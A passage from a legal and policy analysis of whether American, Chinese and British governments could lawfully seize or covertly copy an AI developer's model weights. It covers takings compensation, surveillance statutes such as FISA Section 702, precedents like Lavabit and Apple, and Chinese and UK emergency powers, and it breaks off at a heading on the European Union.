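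One method is to estimate what the developer loses when the government gets a copy. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion in profit before newer models replaced it, including $200 million from the government. If officials keep their copy secret and use it only for their own work, the developer might lose just the $200 million. If the copy reaches a competitor, the developer could lose nearly all of the $5 billion. A 5 per cent chance of such a leak adds an expected loss of 5 per cent of the remaining $4.8 billion, or $240 million, for a total of $440 million. In court, the two sides would argue mostly about how likely a leak is.

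The government would argue that *Monsanto* was about giving competitors an advantage, and that a copy secured on a military network gives them none. This is a good argument for a low award, but it assumes officials can protect the file at least as well as the developer did.

A court could also value the model by what it would cost to reproduce. Training costs are easier to prove than future profits, but they go out of date quickly. If the computing power needed to match a given performance halves every eight months, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $350 million to match a year later, at constant prices for computing. The owner would therefore want the earliest possible valuation date. Neither method compensates a company for uses of its model that it objects to on principle.

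### The major questions doctrine after the tariff case

Under the major questions doctrine, the government must point to clear authorisation from Congress before it uses an extraordinary power. In the tariff case of February 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts considered whether earlier presidents had claimed the same power, how broad it was and how much depended on it. He compared the tariffs, whose effects the government put in the trillions of dollars, with two earlier disputes, one over $430 billion in student debt and the other over nearly $50 billion.

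A demand for weights looks extraordinary on the first of these tests, since no president has openly claimed such a power. Its scale is harder to judge. A single copy of one model might be worth far less than the sums in those cases, and government lawyers would describe the order as a military purchase. The developer would ask the court to consider instead the power being claimed, which would let the president take any frontier model from any American company. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA is openly a statute for directing the economy, so Congress clearly meant to allow some compulsion. He thinks the government's case weakens as its demands move beyond priority access to existing products.

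A developer that relied on the doctrine alone might win only the three votes the doctrine received in the tariff case. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result using ordinary tools of statutory interpretation, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary. The developer would need to persuade them that the ordinary meaning of "materials" or "allocate" does not cover weights.

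Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wrote the main dissent. He argued that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress deliberately gives presidents broad powers. Roberts accepted that presidents have some independent powers abroad but said these don't include imposing tariffs in peacetime. The government would argue that an order for model weights is different because the president commands the armed forces, but in *Youngstown* the Court rejected that power as a basis for seizing domestic property. Kavanaugh's argument also relies on Jackson's distinction between internal and external affairs, and an order for an American company to hand over its own files looks fairly internal.

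### Due process and speech

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing first. Officials can sometimes act before a hearing when the need is urgent. The National Law Review reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted a later hearing in Anthropic's case for that reason. But that case concerned a product ban, which the government could lift. A developer would argue that a hearing after it has delivered its weights is close to worthless, and that the government can hardly claim urgency if it can already use the model through an API. Due process could delay the seizure by a few days, but it would not forbid it.

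The First Amendment arguments depend on whether the government wants a copy of the weights or wants the company to change them. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a dispute over the export of encryption software. A trial judge treated the software as speech, but the appeals court distinguished code that people read from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent and that the law on software remains unsettled.

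An order for a copy also doesn't make the company express anything. The company might do better arguing retaliation, if it could show that officials demanded its weights to punish it for its public statements. In Anthropic's two cases, judges looked at much the same events and disagreed about whether officials had retaliated.

Compelled retraining raises a more serious First Amendment problem. Rozenshtein reasons that if a company's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's refusals forces the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A company has a decent claim to be making editorial choices when it shapes how its model answers moral questions, but a weaker one when the model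 controls a drone or searches surveillance footage.

The government could avoid much of this problem by taking the weights and fine-tuning them itself, because the company would not have to take part. The First Amendment may therefore protect a developer better against an order to change its model than against losing control of it.

### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons to hesitate before blocking a military order. Officials may have intelligence they cannot show in open court, and people could die if a judge wrongly delays a defence against an attack. Congress can also correct an overreaching president by changing the law or withholding funding, though that takes time.

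Kavanaugh's dissent gives two examples of courts accepting broad claims of power. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of settling the hostage crisis. It admitted that no statute specifically authorised this, but relied on the general direction of legislation and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the principal opinion held that a general authorisation of military force covered detaining an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, even though the authorisation did not mention detention.

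Both cases help the government less than they first appear to. Presidents had settled foreign claims for generations, and armies have always detained enemy fighters, but there is no similar tradition of taking a company's trade secrets. The Court decided *Youngstown* during a war and ruled against the president, though it did not doubt that the troops needed steel.

A court would probably accept the president's word that the military needs a model, but would decide for itself whether a statute lets him take it. This deference matters more at the emergency stage, when a judge with a day to read the papers must weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, largely because it deferred to officers' judgement about military readiness.

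### From the order to the appeal

Suppose the government serves an order on a Monday morning and demands the weights within 72 hours. The times below are estimates for a company that has prepared its papers in advance.

| Time after service | What happens in court | What could happen to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 hours | The developer sues, seeks a temporary restraining order and asks the government to hold off | The developer still controls its own copies, but a cloud provider under a similar order might comply |
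| 12–48 hours | An emergency judge hears both sides, perhaps by telephone | If the judge refuses, the developer has about a day to try an appeals court |
| 48–72 hours | If the judge grants the order, the government asks an appeals court to suspend it | Even a one-day suspension might be long enough for delivery |
| 2–5 weeks | The judge considers a preliminary injunction | The weights stay put only if each interim order holds |
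| Months | Appeals, possibly to the Supreme Court | An injunction protects the weights unless a higher court suspends it |

The restraining order matters most because nothing slower would arrive before the deadline. It typically lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it. The steel companies waited 22 days for their injunction, and Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after suing. The Supreme Court took 107 days from argument to decision in the tariff case, even though it had agreed to speed the case up.

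The steel companies' experience also shows how dangerous a short suspension of an injunction could be. The appeals court let Sawyer keep the mills while the case continued, which largely preserved the existing arrangement. Suspending an injunction against delivering weights would allow the delivery, which nobody can undo. A good lawyer would centre the developer's case on this, because the developer would permanently lose the secrecy of its weights, whereas waiting usually only delays the government.

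That argument fails if the government can persuade the judge that waiting would cause equally irreversible harm. The developer could reduce this risk by offering the government priority access to the model through its API while the case continues. A judge could also order the developer to deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with a neutral custodian, without the keys, so that the government could get them quickly if it won. Either arrangement would make it harder for officials to justify needing the weights immediately.

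All this assumes that the government issues its order openly and leaves the developer time to go to court. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models within hours. A developer given a similar deadline to hand over its weights might have to disobey, and risk prosecution, until a judge responded. Justice Douglas warned in *Youngstown* that a president, who commands the military, can use force as well as act quickly. If officials entered a data centre before anyone could file a claim, a judge's order would come too late to stop them copying the weights. A gag order on the cloud provider could keep the developer from learning of the seizure, and so from going to court at all.

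### If the government already has the file

Handing over the weights does not end the court case. In *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities had already obtained copies of recordings under a court order, and the government argued that nothing was left to decide. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy the copies. It recognised that this remedy would be only partial, since officials had already seen the contents.

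A judge who ruled for the developer could order officials to stop using the weights and to delete them, along with any backups and fine-tuned versions. Orders to delete a model have precedent. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The developer could also ask for a ban on sharing the weights with contractors or other agencies, and it would want that ban on the first day.

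Compensation is less certain. The government would owe it if a statute authorised the taking. If the developer proved that no statute did, it might receive less, because the Court in *Youngstown* doubted whether owners could recover compensation for unlawful takings. Appeals judges have since reduced that difference for cases where officials break the law while carrying out their general duties. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authority, but the Court held in *Monsanto* that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality. The Act also does little to stop officials from keeping a copy of the weights and running the model themselves.

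Checking that officials had obeyed would be the hardest part. A judge could order them to preserve the access records and provide a sworn list of every machine that had held the weights and everyone who had access to them. An inspector with a security clearance could then compare the list with the records. Searching for the original file's digital fingerprint would find exact copies but miss versions that someone had fine-tuned or stored at lower precision. To find those, the inspector could look for large files and test whether any models among them behaved like the developer's, but none of these checks would reveal a drive that officials had left off the list.

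The government might also cite state secrets and refuse to discuss a classified network. Judges can examine some classified evidence in private, but they usually depend on officials to tell them what exists. An official who lied would risk punishment for contempt or perjury, which deters lying if someone inside is willing to reveal the truth.

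## Could a secret order obtain the weights from the developer or its cloud provider?

American officials have several ways to make a company produce data and forbid it to tell anyone. Congress granted these powers for gathering evidence of crimes, people's communications and intelligence about foreigners, so they are poorly suited to obtaining an American developer's own product. If an agency openly applied for the weights because it wanted to use the model, the application should fail. But judges usually hear only the government's side of a secret application.

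### Search warrants

A federal search warrant lets officers look for evidence of a crime, the proceeds of the crime, or property used to commit it. A judge must first find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think the search will find them. The owner of the place searched need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a newspaper's offices for photographs of other people's crimes.

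The government cannot get a warrant for a model's weights just because it wants to run the model, and weights are not normally evidence. They could become evidence if prosecutors suspected that a developer had trained its model on stolen data, or that the model had broken into someone's computers, and a judge could then properly approve a warrant for them. The warrant would not entitle the Pentagon to use the model, but the developer would have to trust investigators not to share the weights with other agencies.

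Officers normally leave a receipt for what they take. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3103a, a judge can let them delay telling the owner about a search, usually for up to 30 days, with extensions. Officers may secretly take something only if the judge finds a further reason to allow it, because Congress expected them mostly to look around during these searches.

### Data that a company holds for its customers

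The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets officials demand customers' data from email, telephone and cloud companies. They generally need a warrant for the contents, but can get some records with a subpoena or a court order that is easier to obtain than a warrant. The Act adds nothing to the government's power over weights on a developer's own servers, because those are not a customer's data. A warrant under the Act could probably reach weights on rented servers, because the Act covers material that customers send electronically to a company for storage or processing, and defines electronic communications broadly enough to include transfers of data. The government would still need probable cause to think the weights were evidence.

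A judge can attach a gag order if telling the customer would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise an investigation. The Act sets no maximum length for the order. Since 2017, the Justice Department has generally limited these orders to a year and told prosecutors to approach a business directly, where practical, instead of its cloud provider. The department can change both policies without asking Congress.

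The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge and usually forbids the recipient to discuss it. It can use such a letter to obtain a subscriber's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications company. Other kinds cover financial and credit records. A letter might help officials learn which company hosts a developer's model, but they cannot use it to obtain the contents of a file, so a letter demanding weights would be invalid on its face.

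### Foreign intelligence orders

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after investigators found that the government had spied on Americans for their political views. FISA's ordinary procedure requires the government to show a secret court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The law's rules on physical searches come close to describing a seizure of weights, because they cover entering property to reproduce information and let the court order a custodian to help and to keep the search secret.

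Although an American developer is not a foreign power, one of its employees might be a foreign agent. The court can authorise a search of property that such an agent uses, which might include the developer's servers. The order would have to limit what information about Americans officials could keep, and the officials would struggle to explain why they needed a copy of the whole model to catch a spy.

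#### Section 702

Under Section 702 of FISA, the court approves a set of procedures for up to a year. Officials then direct American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

Section 702 bars the government from intentionally targeting anyone in the United States or any US person abroad (govinfo, *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*). A company incorporated in the United States generally counts as a US person, so officials cannot lawfully use the section to target an American developer. A foreign developer that stores its weights on an American cloud has much less protection. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists terrorism,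 foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade as the subjects the court has approved for collection. A laboratory working for a foreign government could plausibly fall under the foreign governments category, but targeting a purely commercial laboratory would be harder to justify.

In 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help. The law firm ZwillGen (2023) explains that in 2022 the FISA court sided with a provider that had challenged a directive, agreeing that it fell outside the old definition. The published opinion omits the provider's name, but the New York Times identified it as a data centre for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and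 restaurants. It also added "custodian" to the list of people at these companies who must help. ZwillGen thought similar wording in an earlier bill could cover data centres, landlords and perhaps their cleaners.

Under the new definition, a company that only houses a developer's machines could receive a directive. The definition does not change whom the government may target, so a directive to copy an American developer's weights would break the same rule whether it went to a telephone company or a data centre. But a company that only rents out space might be less likely than a large cloud provider to notice or object.

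Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives continue until they expire, and the FISA court can still enforce them and hear providers' challenges. According to the Brennan Center, the court approved the latest procedures on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. Yahoo refused to comply under a similar arrangement during a lapse in 2008 and lost in court.

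In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to renew the section before the new Democratic majority arrived (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). As of early December, Congress had not renewed it. The main dispute is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement of that kind would make little difference to a developer worried about its weights.

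### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record, in real time, who was communicating with one of those users, later identified as Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. The order covered addresses and similar details, not the contents of messages. But Lavabit encrypted its users' connections, so the FBI also wanted the company's private keys, which could have exposed every user's traffic.

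Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the one user's data himself. The government refused, partly because he would not deliver it in real time, and obtained a warrant for the keys. Levison then supplied them as 11 pages of nearly illegible type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable version, which he did after two days. He closed the service the next day, and a gag order stopped him from telling his customers why.

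In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty. It did not decide whether the government could demand the keys, because Levison had not properly raised that argument before the trial judge. He had appeared at an early hearing without a lawyer. A developer that received a secret order would need to raise all its objections at the first hearing, with only days to prepare.

The Lavabit case shows that a judge may order a company to hand over its most sensitive secret even when the government is investigating someone else. But the demand for Lavabit's keys depended on a valid order to monitor a particular user. If officials had no lawful claim to a developer's weights, they would have no claim to the keys that decrypt them either. Levison could also make his keys nearly useless by closing Lavabit, but the government could still use a model's weights after the developer that surrendered them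 shut down.

### Apple's iPhones

In the Apple cases, the government wanted the company to do new work. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. Courts use the Act to carry out powers they already have, so in each case officials first obtained a warrant to search a phone and then asked a court to make Apple help them get into it.

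One phone belonged to a drug suspect in New York. Apple had unlocked similar phones for the government before, but in October 2015 Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked whether the law required it to, and in February 2016 he ruled that it did not. Congress had considered how far technology companies must help investigators and had not imposed this duty. Orenstein thought the government was trying to get a power from a court that Congress had declined to grant.

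Two weeks earlier, a magistrate judge in California had ordered Apple to write software that would disable the security features on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting of December 2015. Apple refused, saying the software would endanger its other customers. The day before the hearing, the government said it might have found another way to unlock the phone, and it soon dropped the case. It later dropped its appeal in New York after someone supplied the passcode, so no appeals court settled the matter.

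A footnote in the government's California brief is more relevant to weights than either ruling. Citing the Lavabit case, prosecutors wrote that they could have demanded Apple's source code and the electronic signature that makes an iPhone accept new software. They suggested that Apple might prefer this because it would mean less work for its engineers. Like weights, the code and signature were secrets on which the company's business depended, and with them the government could have altered the software without Apple's help.

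The government never pressed that demand, and it would find it harder to justify one for weights. Apple's code was a means of opening a phone that officers already had a warrant to search. Investigators do not usually need a model's weights to reach their evidence, so a court would need some other lawful basis for demanding them.

### When the order goes to the cloud provider

A cloud provider under a gag order cannot alert the developer, and it may not be able to object on the developer's behalf. Microsoft sued in 2016 over gag orders that prevented it from telling customers about searches of their data. A judge let Microsoft argue that the orders violated its own right to speak, but not that the searches violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The Justice Department then adopted its 2017 policy on gag orders, and Microsoft dropped the case.

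A provider can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or is too burdensome. The Stored Communications Act protects a provider from lawsuits if it obeys a valid order, but customers can sue one that discloses their data improperly. A provider that receives a legally doubtful demand for weights therefore has some reason to insist on a judge's signature. Once a judge has signed, the provider's legal risk is much smaller than the developer's loss.

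The large cloud providers promise to tell business customers about government demands for their data unless the law forbids it. A gag order does forbid it, so the promise wouldn't help a developer whose weights were demanded in secret. A duty on the provider to contest the order would be more useful. Microsoft promised its business customers in 2020 that it would challenge government requests for their data whenever it had lawful grounds. A developer could ask for similar terms that specifically cover its weights and any gag order.

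What the provider could hand over depends on who holds the encryption keys. If only the developer holds them, the provider can deliver only an encrypted file, and officials would have to go to the developer for the keys, which would reveal their interest in the weights. If the provider holds the keys or runs the model itself, as on Amazon's Bedrock, it can probably supply a working copy unless the system uses encryption that the provider cannot undo.

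### What stops an agency from acting without an order?

The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches and seizures. In a 1972 case about domestic wiretaps, the Supreme Court held that a claim of national security did not excuse the government from getting a warrant. An American developer not controlled by a foreign power is in a similar position to the targets of those wiretaps. Breaking into a private server to read the weights would be a search, even if copying them were not a seizure. Government lawyers might argue that copying is not a seizure because the owner keeps the original, and some judges have accepted that argument about data.

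In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), officials had illegally taken a company's papers, copied them, returned the originals under a court order and then tried to use what they had learned to demand the papers again. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that evidence obtained this way "shall not be used at all". But the usual remedy, keeping the evidence out of a trial, would do little to stop an agency that wanted to run a model. A developer that only suspected copying would also struggle to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their communications or was certain to.

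#### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much intelligence work that FISA does not cover. The Department of Defense's copy of *Executive Order 12333* contains several rules that stand in the way of covert copying:

- Inside the United States, the CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance except for limited purposes such as testing, and generally only the FBI may conduct physical searches without consent.
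- Agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible in the United States or against US persons abroad. This is awkward for an agency that could simply buy access to the model.
- Nobody may join an American organisation for an intelligence agency without disclosing the connection, except under procedures approved by the attorney general. This would apply to an agent who took a job at a developer.
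- If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must find probable cause that it is directed against a foreign power or its agent.

The order lets agencies collect foreign intelligence about companies, but a developer's weights contain little information about any foreign country. It also does not authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute. Its main weakness is that it binds agencies only as long as the president wants it to. A developer cannot sue to enforce it, and in 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without publicly changing it.

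#### The computer-crime exception

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. But the Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity by an American agency, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*. The law against stealing trade secrets has a similar exception for otherwise lawful government activity.

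Neither exception authorises anything by itself. An agency would need separate authority to copy an American developer's weights inside the United States, and neither FISA nor Executive Order 12333 seems to provide it. An official who copied them without that authority would probably be committing a crime. FISA separately makes it a crime for officials to conduct unauthorised surveillance or searches of the kinds it covers. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the president can pardon the offender, so these laws may not deter an official acting on the president's wishes.

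### Copies held abroad

An American cloud provider cannot avoid a warrant by storing the weights in another country. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers to produce data they control, wherever it is stored, even if the local government objects.

Covert copying abroad is subject to weaker rules. In 2008 an appeals court considered the government's search of an American's home in Kenya and monitoring of his telephones, and held that such searches must be reasonable but do not need a warrant (Joel 2023, *The Expiration Date on Privacy Protections for Americans Abroad*). That year Congress filled part of the gap with sections 703 and 704, which required a FISA court order to target a US person abroad. Those sections lapsed with section 702 in June 2026. Orders under them last only 90 days, so the last should have expired by about 10 September.

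The attorney general, a political appointee, now makes the decision a judge used to make, and does so in secret. The test is still whether the target is a foreign power's agent, which an ordinary developer is not. Joel notes that the attorney general's approval cannot compel a provider to help, so an agency would have to get the weights on its own or find someone willing to help.

It is also unclear how well these rules cover an American company's servers abroad. The executive order requires the attorney general's approval for techniques used "within the United States or against a United States person abroad", and a San Francisco company with a server in Dublin does not clearly meet either condition. A subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is not a US person, so officials might argue for even looser rules if it held the weights. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration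 to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer that keeps its weights only in the United States avoids most of this uncertainty about its own government.

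## What could the governments of China, Britain and the European Union do?

China's government has the broadest legal powers to take a model's weights, and its courts are the least able to stop it. Britain has no general peacetime power to take a company's property, but a statute could allow its intelligence services to copy weights in secret. The European Union can inspect a model but not keep it, so the power to requisition one belongs to member states such as France. There is no public record of any of these governments seizing a frontier model's weights.

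### China: expropriation after mobilisation

The Chinese state could already requisition private resources in a crisis, as Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*. The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, adds expropriation. Requisition is temporary use, while expropriation means that the state keeps what it takes, according to Kwiatkowski in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. The difference matters much less for a file than for a ship, because officials can return a file and keep a copy.

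These powers depend on a decision to mobilise. Under the official text, in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the Standing Committee of the national legislature can make that decision when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may use the law's powers before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. Nobody has defined "development interests", and the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) suggests that Beijing could invoke the law short of war.

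Governments as low as county level may then expropriate or requisition civilian resources if stockpiles cannot meet the need in time, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026).

It is less clear that weights are civilian resources. The April draft, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defined these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials used in production, services or daily life. Other articles of the draft listed technology, data and software by name, so a developer could argue that the drafters deliberately left software out of the definition. That argument would probably not protect the weights from seizure, because servers are equipment, and officials who expropriate a server also get any weights stored on it.

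The draft's articles that do name software instead require companies with military research or production tasks to stockpile the data and software they need, and require their suppliers to serve them first once mobilisation begins. Kwiatkowski's account of the final law includes both duties. Priority supply resembles an American rated order and would not by itself give anyone the weights. Stockpiling might give a weapons manufacturer the weights if officials decided that it needed its own copy of a model rather than just an account with the developer.

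A company that refused would have little protection. The draft let officials set a deadline, then force the company to comply and fine it. The law provides for fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses, but a developer that still has its own copy of the weights might struggle to prove any. 聯合新聞網's *中國新版《國防動員法》將生效 台灣應該擔心嗎？* (2026) notes that the law contains no rule on returning expropriated property. It also quotes Beijing's assurance that Taiwanese companies operating lawfully in China need not worry, because the law sets conditions and procedures.

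Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts do not hear challenges to "state acts" concerning national defence. These would include a decision to mobilise, but might not include a county's order to one company. The draft provided for suspending lawsuits that could not proceed normally because of mobilisation. The courts are also "not meaningfully independent" of the Communist Party, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*.

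Under the draft, officials had to register any property they requisitioned and issue a receipt, so whoever held the property would know it had been taken. If they took a cloud provider's servers, however, the receipt would go to the provider, and the developer might never see it.

### China: secret requests in peacetime

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 can be used without mobilisation. Its central power, summarised in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020), lets an intelligence agency require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". Organisations must also keep secret what they learn about intelligence work. With approval, officers may enter restricted premises and examine files. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law* notes that the drafters softened some of the obligations before the law passed but left the language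 broad.

Under China's intelligence law, supplying a copy of a model to help analyse intercepted messages could well count as necessary support. A copy for the army's general use fits the law less well, because the support has to be for intelligence work. But no judge decides what is necessary. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the Central Military Commission alone directs military intelligence, so a civilian ministry couldn't veto a request from it either.

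The Data Security Law of 2021 fits weights better because it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. The police and state security agencies may obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict" approval procedures that do not involve a court. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give these agencies technical help. Its new article on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to take a model. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) quotes the article, which supports research and computing infrastructure and provides for risk monitoring and security supervision.

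### What Beijing is known to have done

The Chinese state's documented actions toward AI companies are milder than its laws allow. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding some employees' passports. That August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that the attempt ran into technical trouble. None of these reports mentioned a demand for weights.

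The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* uses the term "state steering" for officials' use of licences, model registration, public contracts and access to computing to shape what a company does. These tools give officials less need to seize the company, and a takeover might also drive away the engineers who make it valuable. The essay predicts harsher measures only in unusual conditions, such as a war over Taiwan or a developer that became indispensable and resisted guidance. Even then, it predicts that the government would require access and give direct instructions before expropriating the company.

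The evidence on military use is mixed. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. An anonymous American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military and intelligence services, but published no proof. Reuters later found procurement documents in which the military asked for systems using DeepSeek's models. Those documents don't show that DeepSeek cooperated, because the company publishes the weights of its main models and the military can download them like anyone else.

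Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the law makes models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 a "mobilizable asset". That is a fair reading of the law, but Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so officials would need these powers only for models that Chinese companies keep private, for specially trained versions, or for the machines and staff needed to run a model at scale. They may also use the law to find out what resources companies hold. Chinese scholars interviewed by 佟 (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, say companies have a new duty to supply information for surveys of resources that the state could mobilise.

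### Britain: emergency regulations

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary laws in an emergency, and those laws may provide for "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". An emergency can be a war, terrorism or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting communications or supplies of energy or money. A crippling cyberattack would probably qualify, but a wish to catch up with America in AI would not.

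It has long been unclear in English law whether information is property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who read a stolen exam paper could not be guilty of stealing the information in it. A developer might argue that model weights are not property either, but this would gain it little, because emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, and ministers could name model weights in them.

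The other limits are more useful to a company. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate to the emergency. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers may make new ones. Courts can strike them down for breaching the Human Rights Act, which protects companies' possessions as well as people's. Ministers would struggle to take weights this way in secret. They did not use the Civil Contingencies Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

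Parliament can also legislate in a day. It did so on Saturday 12 April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner was preparing to close the company's blast furnaces. The law let ministers direct British Steel's operations and enter the site by force if necessary. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a developer would have much weaker arguments against a similar Act for weights than an American company would have against its own government.

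### Britain: warrants and the Apple dispute

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows an intelligence service to interfere with equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment or "any other information". The last phrase easily covers weights, so the Act provides a clearer written basis for covert copying than anything in American law. A minister can issue an equipment interference warrant only if they consider it necessary for national security, for dealing with serious crime, or for economic well-being where that affects national security. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve it. In urgent cases the commissioner may decide up to three working days after the minister issues the warrant, by which time the copying could be over.

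The warrant can require a telecommunications operator to help and forbid it to tell anyone. The definition of an operator covers most cloud providers. The strongest obstacle is a duty to consider less intrusive means, much like the one in America's Executive Order 12333, but the developer would not be there to point out that officials could buy access instead.

A technical capability notice under the same Act requires an operator to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants, which may include the ability to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. The notice does not authorise officials to collect data, so they would still need a warrant to copy weights. But it could stop a cloud provider from offering storage that the provider itself could not decrypt.

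Apple offered an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, under which only the user could decrypt most of their iCloud backups. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had secretly issued such a notice, ordering Apple to make that data accessible for users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain instead of weakening it, and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

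The British government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and confirmed that Apple had brought a claim about a technical capability notice. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users.

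It is encouraging for developers that a large company could challenge the order and that the order stayed secret for only a few weeks. However, it was exposed by a leak to a newspaper, and American diplomatic pressure seems to have achieved more than the litigation had by then. Apple could also protect its users to some extent by withdrawing a product, as Lavabit's owner did, but that would not help a developer whose weights had already been copied.

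The tribunal has one advantage over American courts, which is that a company can complain without proving that it was a target, as long as it is potentially at risk. But if the tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it normally will not say whether any surveillance took place.

#### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers review the purchase of a company or an asset and impose conditions, block it or unwind it. The Act defines assets to include ideas, information and techniques of economic value, and lists algorithms and software as examples, so weights would count. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

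The government can use this power only when there is a transaction. It could stop a British developer from selling its weights abroad, or require security measures as a condition of a takeover, but it could not order a company that was selling nothing to supply a copy of its weights. Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory behind much of its AI work, in 2014, well before the earliest deals the Act covers.

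### The European Union: inspecting a model

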